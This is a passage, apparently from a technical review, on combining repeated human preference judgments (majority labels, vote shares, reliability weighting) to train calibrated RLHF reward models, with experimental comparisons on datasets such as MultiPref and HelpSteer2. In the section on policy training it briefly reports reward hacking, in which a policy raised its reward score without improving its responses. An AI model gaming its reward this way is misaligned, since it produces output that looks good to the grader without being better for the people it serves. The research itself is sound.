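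Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some judgments don't reflect any preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change in wording can change the answer.

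One team searched two datasets of AI feedback for pairs of ratings that the same person gave on similar prompts. It counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rate responses, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

These figures don't measure how often people change their minds, because most of the pairs were not exact repeats. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the responses were different, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix also reports a rate of 54.9% for a much larger set of PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, which is hard to reconcile with 19.9%.

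Only 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same prompt, response and model. Within these pairs, scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as signs of confusion or inattention, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. Because the team selected these cases for being inconsistent, they show that large swings happen but not how often. The classification depended partly on whether the content seemed to give anyone a reason to have a preference, which made trivial exchanges likely to count as non-attitudes.

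The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts. A researcher judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On these, people's two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. In the other four pairs, the researcher considered one prompt more harmful, so different ratings were appropriate. By the definitions in the appendix, people rated that prompt at least 15 points higher in about 106 cases, yet the overall inconsistency rate of 35.7% includes these cases.

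Ghafouri and colleagues also report that excluding the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. They judged consistency by how much a person's ratings varied across prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's ratings in general. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts could look inconsistent, so this measure is a risky basis for removing annotators.

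Exact repeats would be a better measure and are cheap. In the team's example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Those 500 repeats would give an estimate of overall self-agreement with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The team estimates that judging each annotator's reliability takes at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. HelpSteer3-Preference retains at most about 19 judgments per annotator on average, so a dataset like it could support only an overall estimate.

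### What annotators are for

How to handle disagreement depends both on why people disagree and on whose judgment the dataset should represent. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of the annotator's role: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the designers' standards to cases the designers don't have time to judge. OpenAI's InstructGPT team took this view, writing that it was aligning the model to the researchers' preferences. Disagreement is then mostly noise, and designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. One well-trained annotator per comparison may be enough, though extra annotators help catch mistakes. Keeping only the majority label loses little of value.

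When annotators' judgments are treated as evidence, they give designers information they don't already have. Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to collect more judgments on factual questions. If annotators judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Annotators' expertise therefore matters more than the number of annotators on questions that most people get wrong.

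Annotators can also provide evidence about what the public prefers. The aim is then to estimate how opinion is split, so Coyne recommends using the share of votes instead of a binary label. He also advises against using agreement between annotators to check quality, since a representative group may well disagree. Measuring the split on one comparison takes many judgments, but a reward model can learn overall patterns from one judgment per comparison if the annotators are representative.

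On the authority account, annotators have some right to decide how the model should behave, like a small legislature. According to Coyne, a lone annotator has no such right. For a group to have it, the members must be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer probably has to agree to accept their decisions. Three to five people can hardly represent the public on a single comparison, so this account requires either much larger panels or a representative pool across the whole dataset. Majority rule, the usual way to settle disagreements, is easier to defend when people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win others.

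Mixing these accounts causes problems. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers makes sense under extension but defeats the purpose of consulting the public. Similarly, NVIDIA's practice of keeping only the three most similar judgments may help identify a correct answer, but it distorts an estimate of how opinion divides. Vague instructions can mix the accounts within a single dataset if some annotators try to apply company policy while others give their own opinion. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why agreement is often low.

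He mainly recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing the right account for each. For example, a developer could ask several experts whether a response is accurate and use their majority verdict, then ask a representative sample whether its tone is appropriate and keep the vote share.

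## Turning several judgments into one training target

A developer with several judgments of the same comparison has to decide what the reward model should learn from them. The choice affects how confident the model becomes and whose judgments it predicts.

### Four treatments of the same votes

Suppose two raters prefer response A and one prefers B. On a scale from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better), their ratings are −2, −1 and 1. The table shows four ways to train on these ratings, where p is the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers A.

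| Treatment | Training data | Loss | Best p for this comparison alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A | −log p | 100% |
| Vote share | A with probability 2/3 | −⅔ log p − ⅓ log(1 − p) | 67% |
| Rounded mean | −1: A is slightly better | −log p, times the strength of 1 | 100% |
| Pooled judgments | A, A and B as three examples | −2 log p − log(1 − p) | 67% |

The loss for the rounded mean follows HelpSteer2-Preference, which multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference. A stronger average gives the comparison more weight but doesn't change the target, which is still that A is preferred with probability 1.

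A rounded mean also mixes the strength of preferences with the level of agreement. Three verdicts of −1 give −1, but so do verdicts of −3, −2 and 1. Verdicts of −1, −1 and 3 give zero, because the one strong preference cancels the two slight ones.

Vote shares don't record how strongly annotators prefer a response, and they need a rule for ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. One vote for A and two ties therefore give A the same two-thirds share as two votes for A and one for B, even though no annotator preferred B in the first case.

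*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* distinguishes vote shares from label smoothing. Label smoothing makes every label slightly less certain, for example 95% instead of 100%, whether or not the raters disagreed.

### Why pooled judgments and vote shares are nearly equivalent

If a of k raters prefer A, the total loss over the pooled judgments is

−a log p − (k − a) log(1 − p) = k × [−(a/k) log p − (1 − a/k) log(1 − p)].

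The expression in square brackets is the loss on the vote share. If every comparison has the same number of judgments, k, pooling multiplies the whole loss by k, so the same model minimizes it. If k varies, pooling gives more weight to comparisons with more judgments, but dividing each judgment's loss by its comparison's k removes this difference.

The two treatments can still produce different training steps, depending on how the judgments are batched. If all the judgments on a comparison are in the same batch, the model's update has the same direction as it would with the vote share. If they are spread across batches, one step may push the model toward A and a later one toward B.

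Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared training on vote shares with training on one vote at a time. They proved that drawing a vote at random gives the same loss on average but adds noise to the updates. For a two-way choice with vote share q, the added noise is proportional to 2q(1 − q), the chance that two randomly drawn votes differ. The added noise is zero when the votes are unanimous and largest when they split evenly.

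They tested this on 10,000 images with many human labels each. With five votes per image, log loss against the full set of human labels was 0.586 when training on vote shares and 0.565 when cycling through the individual votes. Cycling also gave lower loss with 10, 25 and 50 votes per image. But the loss for vote shares was higher with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that chance variation between runs was about as large as some of the gains. With the full set of labels, vote shares and randomly drawn votes gave almost identical results.

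These image models trained for 200 passes through the data, enough to use many votes on each image. A reward model that trains for one pass would use only one vote per comparison. Developers can avoid this by including every judgment in the pass, preferably with all the judgments on a comparison in the same batch, as InstructGPT's team did with its correlated pairs.

### How majority labels make a model overconfident

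Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A in each of many similar comparisons. The chance that a majority of three annotators prefers A is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. A model trained on these majorities therefore learns to predict 78% instead of 70%.

| Label | Chance that the label is A | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 0.700 | 0.85 |
| Majority of three | 0.784 | 1.29 |
| Majority of five | 0.837 | 1.64 |
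| Three unanimous votes, with split votes dropped | 0.927 | 2.54 |

The model is calibrated to panels but overconfident about individuals. A test set with majority labels from panels of the same size would not reveal this overconfidence, because the model is calibrated to those labels. Detecting it requires individual judgments.

Dropping split votes increases the score difference even more than using a majority does. Among comparisons with three unanimous votes, the odds that the label is A are the original odds cubed, so the score difference triples. The HelpSteer2-Preference filters have this effect on comparisons with three judgments because they keep only the unanimous ones.

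The exaggeration is fairly uniform across comparisons. With three votes, the score difference grows by a factor of about 1.5 near an even split and 1.6 when 90% of people agree. With five votes, the factors are 1.9 and 2.2. A developer could correct most of the exaggeration by dividing the scores by a constant, or by raising the penalty weight β during policy training.

Choosing the right constant requires knowing the panel size k or having some individual judgments. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) proved in *How many labelers do you have?* that majority labels alone cannot determine the original scale if the number of labelers and the shape of their response curve are unknown. A dataset that releases only majority labels should therefore at least report k.

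### When each target is appropriate

A majority label suits comparisons where annotators disagree mostly because of independent errors. If they disagree because they want different things, the vote share or the pooled judgments are more suitable. A rounded mean is useful when the strength of preferences matters, but it gives extra influence to raters who tend to choose extreme grades.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats such choices as voting problems and notes that the best way to combine labels depends on how annotators are assumed to make errors. In a simplified linear model, Cheng and colleagues found that if all labelers follow the logistic curve the model assumes, the variance of the error in the learned ranking shrinks in proportion to 1/k when training uses all the labels, but only to 1/√k when it uses majority labels.

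Majority labels are less efficient because they do not record the size of the majority. A large panel will almost always choose A whether 70% or 95% of people prefer it, so only comparisons close to an even split give much information about the strength of preferences.

The advantage of using all the labels can disappear if the assumed curve is wrong, for example because some labelers are more reliable than others. In that case, adding labels eventually stops reducing the error when training uses all of them, but keeps reducing it slowly when training uses the majority label. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues found better calibration and lower classification error with all the labels. Their theory describes large panels, so it is little help in predicting the exact difference at k = 3.

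*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that matching vote shares can be the wrong goal when training a language model directly on preferences. Its toy problem has 100 possible actions, with training data clustered around two of them. A policy trained to match the preference probabilities chose a low-reward action most often, because that action was common in the data and the preference against it was modest. Training on binary labels moved the policy toward high-reward actions. This argument against vote shares is weaker when there is a separate reward model, because a developer could get a similar effect by lowering β.

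### Learning vote shares from a few judgments

Three votes give a very imprecise estimate of the share of people who prefer each response. If 70% of people prefer A, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 3), or about 0.26. All three votes will be for A 34% of the time, and most will be for B 22% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 84 votes.

A reward model can still learn the share because the errors average out across similar comparisons. If 100 comparisons all have a 70% share and each gets three votes, the standard error of the combined share is 0.026. One vote on each of 300 such comparisons gives the same standard error.

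*Judging with Confidence* used this property to train a judge model on single verdicts. The judge stated a probability and received a reward based on the Brier score or the log score. One verdict can't show whether a stated 70% was right, but the average reward over many verdicts is highest when the stated probability matches the true share.

This works only if the model generalizes instead of memorizing each comparison. A model that memorized the votes would predict a 67% preference for A after two votes for A and one for B, but close to 100% after three votes for A. If 70% of all annotators prefer A, 37% of three-person panels will still be unanimous, either for A or for B. Training on vote shares therefore reduces the overconfidence that comes from memorizing but doesn't eliminate it.

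### Weighting votes by rater reliability

All of these treatments give each rater an equal vote. A method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 instead estimates how reliable each rater is and combines the votes accordingly. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to preference data, where the true preference could be A, B or a tie.

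The method estimates a table for each rater, called a confusion matrix. It contains the probability of each verdict given each true preference, such as how often the rater declares a tie when A is better. The true preferences are unknown, so the method alternates between two estimates:

1. It starts from the majority verdicts and estimates each rater's confusion matrix as if those verdicts were correct.
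2. It uses the matrices to calculate the probability of each true preference on every comparison.
3. It updates the matrices with these probabilities and repeats until the estimates settle.

For example, suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, while one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand and ties are impossible, the odds in favor of A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25. The method therefore gives A a probability of only 20%, even though its vote share is 67%.

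The 20% is the probability that A is truly better, not the share of people who prefer it. The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference, so it treats people with consistent minority tastes as unreliable. Huang and colleagues say that this preference is a statistical summary that need not be objectively correct, but the calculation still gives less weight to people who often disagree with the consensus.

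Estimating raters' reliability requires overlap in the items they judge. In the simplest case, with two possible verdicts and independent errors, two raters who are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). One agreement rate can't determine two unknown accuracies, but three raters give three agreement rates for three unknowns. If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the raters' accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, assuming they all do better than chance.

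HelpSteer2 shows why this is hard with a large pool. If about 1,000 annotators had divided its 10,681 comparisons evenly and at random, with three per comparison, each would have judged about 32. The roughly 32,000 overlaps would be spread across nearly 500,000 possible pairs of annotators, so only about one pair in 16 would have judged the same comparison. The method can use indirect links through other annotators, but 32 judgments are few for estimating a full confusion matrix. Even if the truth were known and the three outcomes were equally common, an estimated accuracy of 80% on one of them would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

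MultiPref is better suited to the method. Its 227 annotators averaged 184 judgments each, and two chosen at random would share about 2.4 comparisons. Huang and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.646 on a measure where random guessing gives 0.33. Some annotators scored below 0.4, mainly because they had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as one person. This produced six "annotators" with reliabilities from 0.479 to 0.699. These differences may not reflect individual people, since the later positions exist mainly for contested responses.

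The method also raised the share of comparisons labeled as ties, from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues dropped the ties from training and gave more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agreed. With equally reliable raters and no ties, three unanimous votes would get a weight of 0.88 and a 2–1 split 0.54. In the earlier example with a 70% share, this weighting would raise the fitted score difference from 1.29 to 1.46, making the model more overconfident about individuals.

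Simple reliability weighting may not change the result when there are only three votes. If each vote is weighted in proportion to the rater's accuracy, and every accuracy is between 50% and 100%, one rater can never outvote two. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that this kind of weighting gave the same results as majority voting with three votes. The Dawid–Skene method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting, but the annotators were simulated. When no annotators were deliberately misleading, its advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points.

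### Inferring reliability with little or no overlap

With one judgment per comparison, the standard Dawid–Skene method estimates that every rater is perfect, because each rater's verdict is also the majority verdict. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) solved this problem by comparing each rater with an image classifier trained on the raw labels. They estimated each rater's errors from disagreements with the classifier's predictions, then retrained the classifier with labels adjusted for those errors. The method assumes that a careful rater will agree with the classifier more often than one who guesses.

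Estimating workers' reliability from their agreement with the model requires many labels per worker and a model that hasn't memorized those labels, since a model that had would agree with everyone. In preference data, this method could also classify workers with unusual tastes as careless.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates item scores and rater competence together. In its model, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of c × (r(A) − r(B)), where r is an item's score and c is the rater's competence, which is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who deliberately gives the wrong answer. Raters don't need to judge the same comparison as long as the same items recur in different comparisons. But in most language-model datasets, each response appears in only one or a few comparisons, so a reward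 model would have to connect the comparisons by recognizing similar responses.

Doubling every score difference and halving every c leaves all the model's predictions unchanged, so the scale of the scores is ambiguous. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by convention, which is enough for ranking. To turn the scores into calibrated probabilities, a developer also has to choose whose verdict to predict, such as a typical rater's or an ideal rater's.

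Methods also differ in how they represent carelessness. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes raters who sometimes guess at random and otherwise judge carefully, and raters who respond more weakly to every difference in quality, as in Shejole and colleagues' model. Suppose one rater guesses half the time and another responds more weakly, with c = 0.5. If 70% of careful raters prefer A, both choose it about 60% of the time. If 98% prefer A, the first chooses it 74% of the time and the second 87.5%. Easy comparisons are therefore especially useful for telling the two kinds of carelessness apart.

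*Users as Annotators* avoids repeated comparisons by having each user choose between responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users might prefer the stronger model's response 74% of the time, while users who guess would choose it 50% of the time. The method estimates a user's attentiveness from where their own rate falls between these figures. This requires knowing the attentive users' rate in advance, because a user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive to a small difference between the models or inattentive to a large one. *Users as Annotators* suggests estimating that rate from a few tens of expert judgments.

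Developers can also measure each annotator's reliability directly. One way is to include golden questions, which are test comparisons with known answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* argues that checking against experts works poorly when annotators can legitimately disagree, and proposes checking each person's consistency instead. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying the loss on each annotator's labels by a reliability score, based on whether the annotator's answers stay the same over time and when the wording or order changes. This score requires repeated judgments from the same person, but different people don't need to judge the same comparisons.

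If each person judges only one pair of responses, no method can fully recover the different tastes in the population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying these tastes requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, half of one population might rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another population, half might rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Both populations divide evenly on every pair, but B is nobody's favorite in the first and the favorite of half the people in the second.

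## Reward models trained on the same comparisons with different labels

Some experiments hold the comparisons fixed and change only how many judgments the reward model learns from, or how those judgments are combined. They show what repeated judgments add once a developer has paid for them, but not whether they were worth buying, since the same money could have paid for new comparisons. With human judgments, the choice of label has had no consistent effect on the models' accuracy but a clearer effect on their confidence.

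### Accuracy

*Diverging Preferences* fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with aggregated labels and once with pooled judgments. On HelpSteer2, it also trained regression models, which predict a rating for each response instead of a preference between two. It tested each model on 500 held-out comparisons from the dataset it was trained on and scored it against all the annotators' labels.

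| Type of model | Dataset | Aggregated labels | Pooled judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | MultiPref | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | HelpSteer2 | 68.3% | 67.8% |
| Regression | HelpSteer2 | 66.9% | 67.5% |

With 500 comparisons, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points. Several labels per comparison reduce this somewhat, but not below 1 point. The largest gap in the table is 1.5 points, so we can't tell from this experiment which treatment is more accurate.

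The two treatments also differed in the amount of training. Pooling turns each MultiPref comparison into up to four training examples. The researchers used the same batch size for both treatments, so a pass through the pooled data involved up to four times as many updates, at the same learning rate. They reduced the effect of this difference by testing each model every quarter of a pass and keeping the best version.

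*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares vote shares with majority labels on four datasets. People supplied the judgments in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, but ten reward models supplied the votes in PersonalLLM. The PersonalLLM results are therefore evidence about the training method but not about the effect of asking more people. The researchers dropped evenly split comparisons from all four datasets.

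They tested the models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark built from individual users' votes on Chatbot Arena. Each cell in the table gives the result for vote shares first and majority labels second.

| Training data | Model size | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7% / 58.6% | 55.6% / 56.2% | 0.248 / 0.288 |
| MultiPref | 3B | 71.7% / 75.9% | 59.3% / 57.1% | 0.236 / 0.295 |
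| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% / 69.0% | 60.4% / 59.9% | 0.234 / 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2% / 73.5% | 57.3% / 57.4% | 0.241 / 0.241 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% / 85.1% | 60.4% / 60.0% | 0.248 / 0.235 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1% / 64.8% | 59.0% / 59.0% | 0.276 / 0.291 |
| HelpSteer3 | 3B | 79.4% / 77.7% | 60.9% / 60.3% | 0.267 / 0.285 |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% / 68.6% | 57.5% / 58.5% | 0.262 / 0.310 |

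Neither majority labels nor vote shares consistently produced more accurate models. On RewardBench, majority labels did better for the two smaller models trained on MultiPref, while vote shares did better for the largest. The smallest model trained on MultiPref's vote shares was right 44.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so its 14-point deficit relative to the majority-label version may be peculiar to that training run. The paper gives one figure for each model and no measure of variation between runs. On PPE-P, the two treatments were within 1 point of each other in every row but one.

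Small differences in accuracy are not surprising, because a vote share and a majority label from the same judgments always favor the same response and differ only in how strongly they favor it. The gap that Wang and colleagues found between averaging all the judgments and averaging the three most similar was also too small to interpret.

### Confidence

The models in *Diverging Preferences* differed more in their predicted probabilities. The next table shows the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model gave to the response it favored.

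| Held-out comparisons | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, pooled | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

On MultiPref, pooling roughly halved the score differences implied by these averages, both for clear preferences and for ties. This is similar to the effect predicted by the earlier calculation for panels of three to five raters, in which majority labels inflate all score differences by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.2. Pooling therefore seems to have rescaled the model's scores more than it improved the model's ability to tell clear comparisons from close ones. On HelpSteer2, pooling reduced the score differences much less.

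The averages for ties somewhat exaggerate the problem. A model's favored response always has a probability of at least 50%, so errors in either direction raise the average.

The Brier scores on PPE-P follow the same pattern. Vote shares gave a lower (better) score in six of the eight rows, with the largest gains from human judgments on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, the two treatments scored the same for the small model, and majority labels did better for the large one. MultiPref's annotators agreed less than HelpSteer2's, so a majority label leaves out more disagreement in MultiPref.

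Training on vote shares reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it. A model that always predicts 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, and the models trained on HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM did worse than this with either kind of label. HelpSteer3's public data contains only the three most similar judgments on each comparison, so vote shares calculated from it overstate agreement, which may partly explain the HelpSteer3 result.

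PPE-P has one vote for each comparison and RewardBench has one correct answer for each, so neither can test whether a model predicts how opinion splits on a particular comparison.

Repeated labels can correct a wrong label and record how people's answers split. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates these two effects in image classification, using new human labels for images of handwritten digits. On images that people disagreed about, replacing the original label with the new majority label raised accuracy by 1.7 points for a simple network and lowered it by 0.4 points for a deeper one. Switching from the majority label to soft labels then added 0.9 and 4.9 points, respectively.

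The networks trained on soft labels also matched the human votes on contested images more closely than those trained on the original labels did. This supports keeping vote shares, although being unsure what a blurry digit is differs from disagreeing about how long an answer should be.

### Recognizing contested comparisons

A developer may want a reward model to identify contested comparisons, for example to treat them differently during policy training. *Diverging Preferences* tested this ability on the sharp disagreements described earlier, in which annotators significantly preferred opposite responses. For the Bradley-Terry models, the paper took a small score difference as a sign of disagreement.

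They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random contested comparison as more contested than a random uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, pooled judgments | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each response | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating | Not applicable | 0.648 |

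At the rates given earlier, about 55 of MultiPref's 500 test comparisons and 75 of HelpSteer2's were sharp disagreements. The standard errors are therefore about 0.04, and the Bradley-Terry results are consistent with guessing. NVIDIA's Nemotron reward model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.400 on MultiPref. It tended to score the two responses further apart on contested comparisons than on others.

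A single score difference is a poor signal of disagreement because it can be small either when annotators see little to choose between the responses or when they have strong preferences in opposite directions. The mean-and-variance model can represent both cases. It treats each response's reward as a bell curve and predicts a tie if the difference between two rewards is below 0.5, a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and a significant preference if it is above 1.5. When two responses have equal means, the model predicts mostly ties if the curves are narrow and many significant preferences in both directions if they are wide.

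The researchers trained this model to match the full mix of annotators' verdicts on each comparison. Its accuracy was 66.4% on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2, almost the same as that of the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. It could detect some disagreement without becoming less accurate.

Repeated judgments may not be the only reason for this. The mean-and-variance model also learned from ties and the strength of preferences. A simpler version, which ignored both and treated the two responses' rewards as independent, had AUROC scores of 0.549 and 0.573 and much lower accuracy. The researchers didn't train either version on one judgment per comparison, so we don't know how many judgments the method needs.

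They also applied the model that predicts ratings to WildBench, a benchmark of real user prompts, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of these, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and another eight were unclear requests. This suggests the model finds real disagreements, although the researchers report no similar check on the other prompts.

Models that predict a variance need something to fix its scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preference probabilities unchanged. The thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale in the model above. The anchor method instead adds labels for whether each response meets a low and a high standard of quality. It was more accurate than either Bradley-Terry treatment in most tests. However, its extra labels came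 from a reward model or language-model judges, so the improvement is not evidence for collecting more human judgments.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses several reward models to represent disagreement among annotators. Each model counts as a weighted vote for the response it scores higher, and the weighted share of votes for a response should match the share of annotators who preferred it. The researchers trained the models one at a time, each on the gap between the annotators' vote share and the vote share of the models already in the ensemble.

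With two to four models, the ensembles matched held-out vote shares better than any single model that gives its whole vote to one response. For example, if 75% of annotators prefer A, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.25², or 0.0625, while four equally weighted models can split three to one and have no error. The baseline was a favorable case for the single model, because it always picked the response that most held-out annotators preferred. But a single ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 75%, and the study doesn't compare training on vote shares with training on majority labels.

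### Effects on policy training

Vote shares and majority labels differed most clearly in practice when researchers used the reward models to improve another model's responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* tested two such uses with 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref. In best-of-N selection, the reward model picked the best of up to 64 responses. In policy training, its scores served as the reward for a 1-billion-parameter language model. The researchers evaluated the results with a larger existing reward model instead of human judges.

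Reward models trained on vote shares and on majority labels performed similarly in best-of-N selection. In policy training, responses quickly got worse with the majority-label model. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its responses.

These results fit the idea that majority labels mainly inflate score differences. The size of those differences affects policy training but not best-of-N selection. The listed settings give one value, 0.02, for the penalty on moving away from the original language model. A higher penalty for the majority-label model might have removed much of its disadvantage.

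### One judgment against many

All these experiments compare ways of using several judgments per comparison. A developer deciding whether to collect more than one would also want to know how a model trained on one random judgment per comparison compares with a model trained on all of them. There appears to be no clean published test of this with human preference data.

The closest studies with human labels address different questions. *ResponseRank* uses single random judgments from MultiPref to test a method for learning preference strength, and Gooding and Mansoor changed which comparisons were in the training set. MultiPref has four judgments on each comparison, so researchers could test the effect of additional labels directly by training reward models on one, two or three of them and scoring the models against the rest.

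Liu and colleagues ran a version of this test with simulated preferences in the study that also examined ties. They used an existing reward model to compute the exact probability that A was preferred in each comparison. They then trained small models either on that probability or on a single random draw from it, which is like one person's judgment. They also tried random labels with three or five possible values, whose average still equaled the exact probability.

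The table shows average accuracy over five training runs. "Similar" refers to held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data.

| Training label | Llama, similar | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, similar | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five values | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three values | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
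| One random draw | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On similar comparisons, training on the exact probabilities added at most half a point, no more than the variation between runs. The models trained on single draws predicted the exact probabilities almost as well as the models trained on those probabilities, with a log loss of 0.574 compared with 0.571 for Llama, and 0.571 compared with 0.570 for Gemma. With tens of thousands of comparisons, the errors in single judgments had largely averaged out.

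Training on the exact probability raised the RewardBench score by about 5 points, far more than the variation between runs. Using the exact probability is equivalent to asking an unlimited number of people, so labels from a real panel would raise the score less.

The three-value labels give a rough idea of how much less. When the exact probability is 75%, the label is "A" half the time and "tie" half the time. The label's variance is then 0.0625, the same as for the average of three independent votes. At 90% the label is about as noisy as an average of two votes, and at 60% as an average of six. Labels this noisy produced about two-thirds of the RewardBench gain for Llama and three-quarters for Gemma. If human judgments behaved the same way, the first few judgments on each comparison would provide most of the benefit.

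The gain would probably be smaller with human labels. The reward model that supplied the probabilities was at the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, so its precise labels trained the small models to prefer the answers that RewardBench counts as correct. Human vote shares may match those answers less closely. The gain also depended on the training method. When Liu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with hinge loss, which stops rewarding a model for widening the score difference once it is large enough, the gap on RewardBench fell to 2.2 points.

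### How test labels can change the winner

How two reward models compare can depend on how many people judged each test item. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A in every comparison. A model trained on vote shares predicts 70%, while one trained on majority labels from panels of three predicts 78%.

| Test label | Accuracy of both models | Brier score, predicting 70% | Brier score, predicting 78% |
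|---|---|---|---|
| One person's judgment | 70% | 0.210 | 0.217 |
| Majority of three | 78% | 0.176 | 0.169 |
| Majority of five | 84% | 0.155 | 0.139 |
| A is always correct | 100% | 0.090 | 0.047 |

The model trained on vote shares has a better Brier score against individual judgments, while the model trained on majority labels scores better against everything else. Benchmarks with one correct answer, such as RewardBench, favor the more confident model most strongly if it picks the right response. A model trained on vote shares to predict how people's preferences split is therefore at a disadvantage on RewardBench.

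The choice of test labels can also change which model has the higher accuracy. Suppose 95% of people agree on half the comparisons (the clear ones) and 55% agree on the rest (the close ones). Model X picks the more popular response on all the clear comparisons and 60% of the close ones. Model Y picks it on 90% of the clear comparisons and 80% of the close ones. Measured against the population's majority preference, Y is more accurate, at 85% to X's 80%. Measured against individual judgments, X is more accurate, at 73% to Y's 69.5%, because picking the less popular response contradicts 95% of people on a clear comparison and only 55% on a close one.

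*Diverging Preferences* and *ResponseRank* both use MultiPref, but their accuracy figures are not comparable. *Diverging Preferences* measures accuracy against individual labels, while *ResponseRank* uses majority labels and leaves out ties, which make up 26% of the judgments in its version of the dataset.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* recommends matching the measure to both the labels and the predictions. It uses the Brier score when the test set has vote shares and the model predicts probabilities, and regret when the model only picks a response. Regret is the share of people who prefer the more popular response minus the share who prefer the model's choice. Picking a response that 45% of people prefer has a regret of 0.10 and picking one that 5% prefer has a regret of 0.90, although accuracy against a majority label counts each as one mistake.

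## More judgments per comparison or more comparisons on a fixed budget

Whether repeated judgments are worth the money depends partly on what it costs to produce a comparison and what it costs to have someone judge it.

### What a budget buys

If producing a comparison costs c and each judgment costs j, then

budget = n × (c + k × j).

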